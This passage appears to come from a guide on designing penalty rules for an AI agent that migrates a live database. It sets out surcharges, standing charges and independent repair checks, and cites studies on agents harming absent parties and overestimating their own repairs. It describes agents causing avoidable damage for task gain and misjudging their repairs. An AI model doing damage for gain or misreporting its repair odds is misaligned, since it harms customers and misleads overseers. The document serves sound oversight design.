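Full credit for repair suits a disposable copy of the database that no customer or colleague uses. An agent can try a risky conversion there, restore the copy and try again, and a penalty that remained after the repair would discourage useful experiments. To give full credit elsewhere, the designer would need good evidence that the repairs work, that the damage does no harm in the meantime and that the owner accepts the replacement as equal to the original.

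The verified-undo rule is best for temporary changes that are part of the work, such as switching off an unused index to load records faster. A standing charge could push the agent towards a much slower method for no benefit. In the original case, with a 99% chance of an exact undo and no harm in the meantime, the quick plan is worth 9.95 points to the owner, but the surcharge rule would still make the agent choose the careful plan, which is worth 8.

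For a live database, the surcharge rule is the best of the four because the damage is avoidable, it can reach customers before anyone repairs it, and the owner still wants a repair after an accident. The verified-undo rule should apply only to changes on a list agreed in advance.

### The designer's decisions in order

1. **Name the task effects.** The owner lists the changes that should stay, such as merged duplicates, and the agent asks about large changes that are missing from the list.

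2. **Fix the baseline.** A program that the agent doesn't control records the database before work starts and estimates how it would have changed without the agent.

3. **Choose the currency.** The owner decides which differences between two records matter and what would count as an equal replacement.

4. **Arrange the check.** Someone other than the agent confirms each repair, including whether other people's later work is still there.

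5. **Choose a rule for each kind of damage.** Temporary changes to an index and emails to customers need different rules, even within one migration.

6. **Set the standing charge.** It has to exceed what the agent gains by doing the damage, which is 2 points here, and the designer shouldn't reduce it because a repair seems likely. Lindner and colleagues warn against starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it in fixed steps until the agent behaves well, because one step can take it from doing nothing to doing damage. Overman and Bayati instead adjust the weight of the penalty while the agent works, with a guaranteed limit on the rate of violations.

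7. **Set the surcharge.** It has to exceed the effort of a repair divided by the chance of success. With an effort of 1 and a *q* of 0.4, that is 2.5 points. Ready-made repairs reduce the effort. The system described by Perera, Leymann and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, uses a log to supply the compensating steps, and on complex problems it was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in time and text processed than leaving recovery to a language model. The designer can also turn the surcharge into a running charge if the harm grows with every hour.

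8. **Check that the agent still does useful work.** If the quick plan is the only one available and the owner would accept the damage, the two charges together must stay below the 10 points that the task earns. In an experiment from *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favors for one team that might harm another, absent team. A penalty cut the share of risky favors that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favors, 70.5% instead of 77.5%.

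9. **Limit what a repair may change.** Trofimov and Novikov point out that a record of what the failed code touched is evidence of what happened, not permission to change it again. The designer should list the commands that a repair may use and set the cost of handing it to a person.

10. **Test the agent's estimates of its own repairs.** The designer damages copies of the database on purpose, asks the agent how likely it is to repair them and compares the answers with the results. Kaddour and colleagues found that asking a model to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, though for GPT-5.2-Codex a simple statistical correction worked better. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) goes further and trains agents to predict success from the actual outcomes of their attempts. Until the estimates are accurate on conditions like those of the live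 system, the designer should not use a rule under which the agent's choice of plan depends on them.
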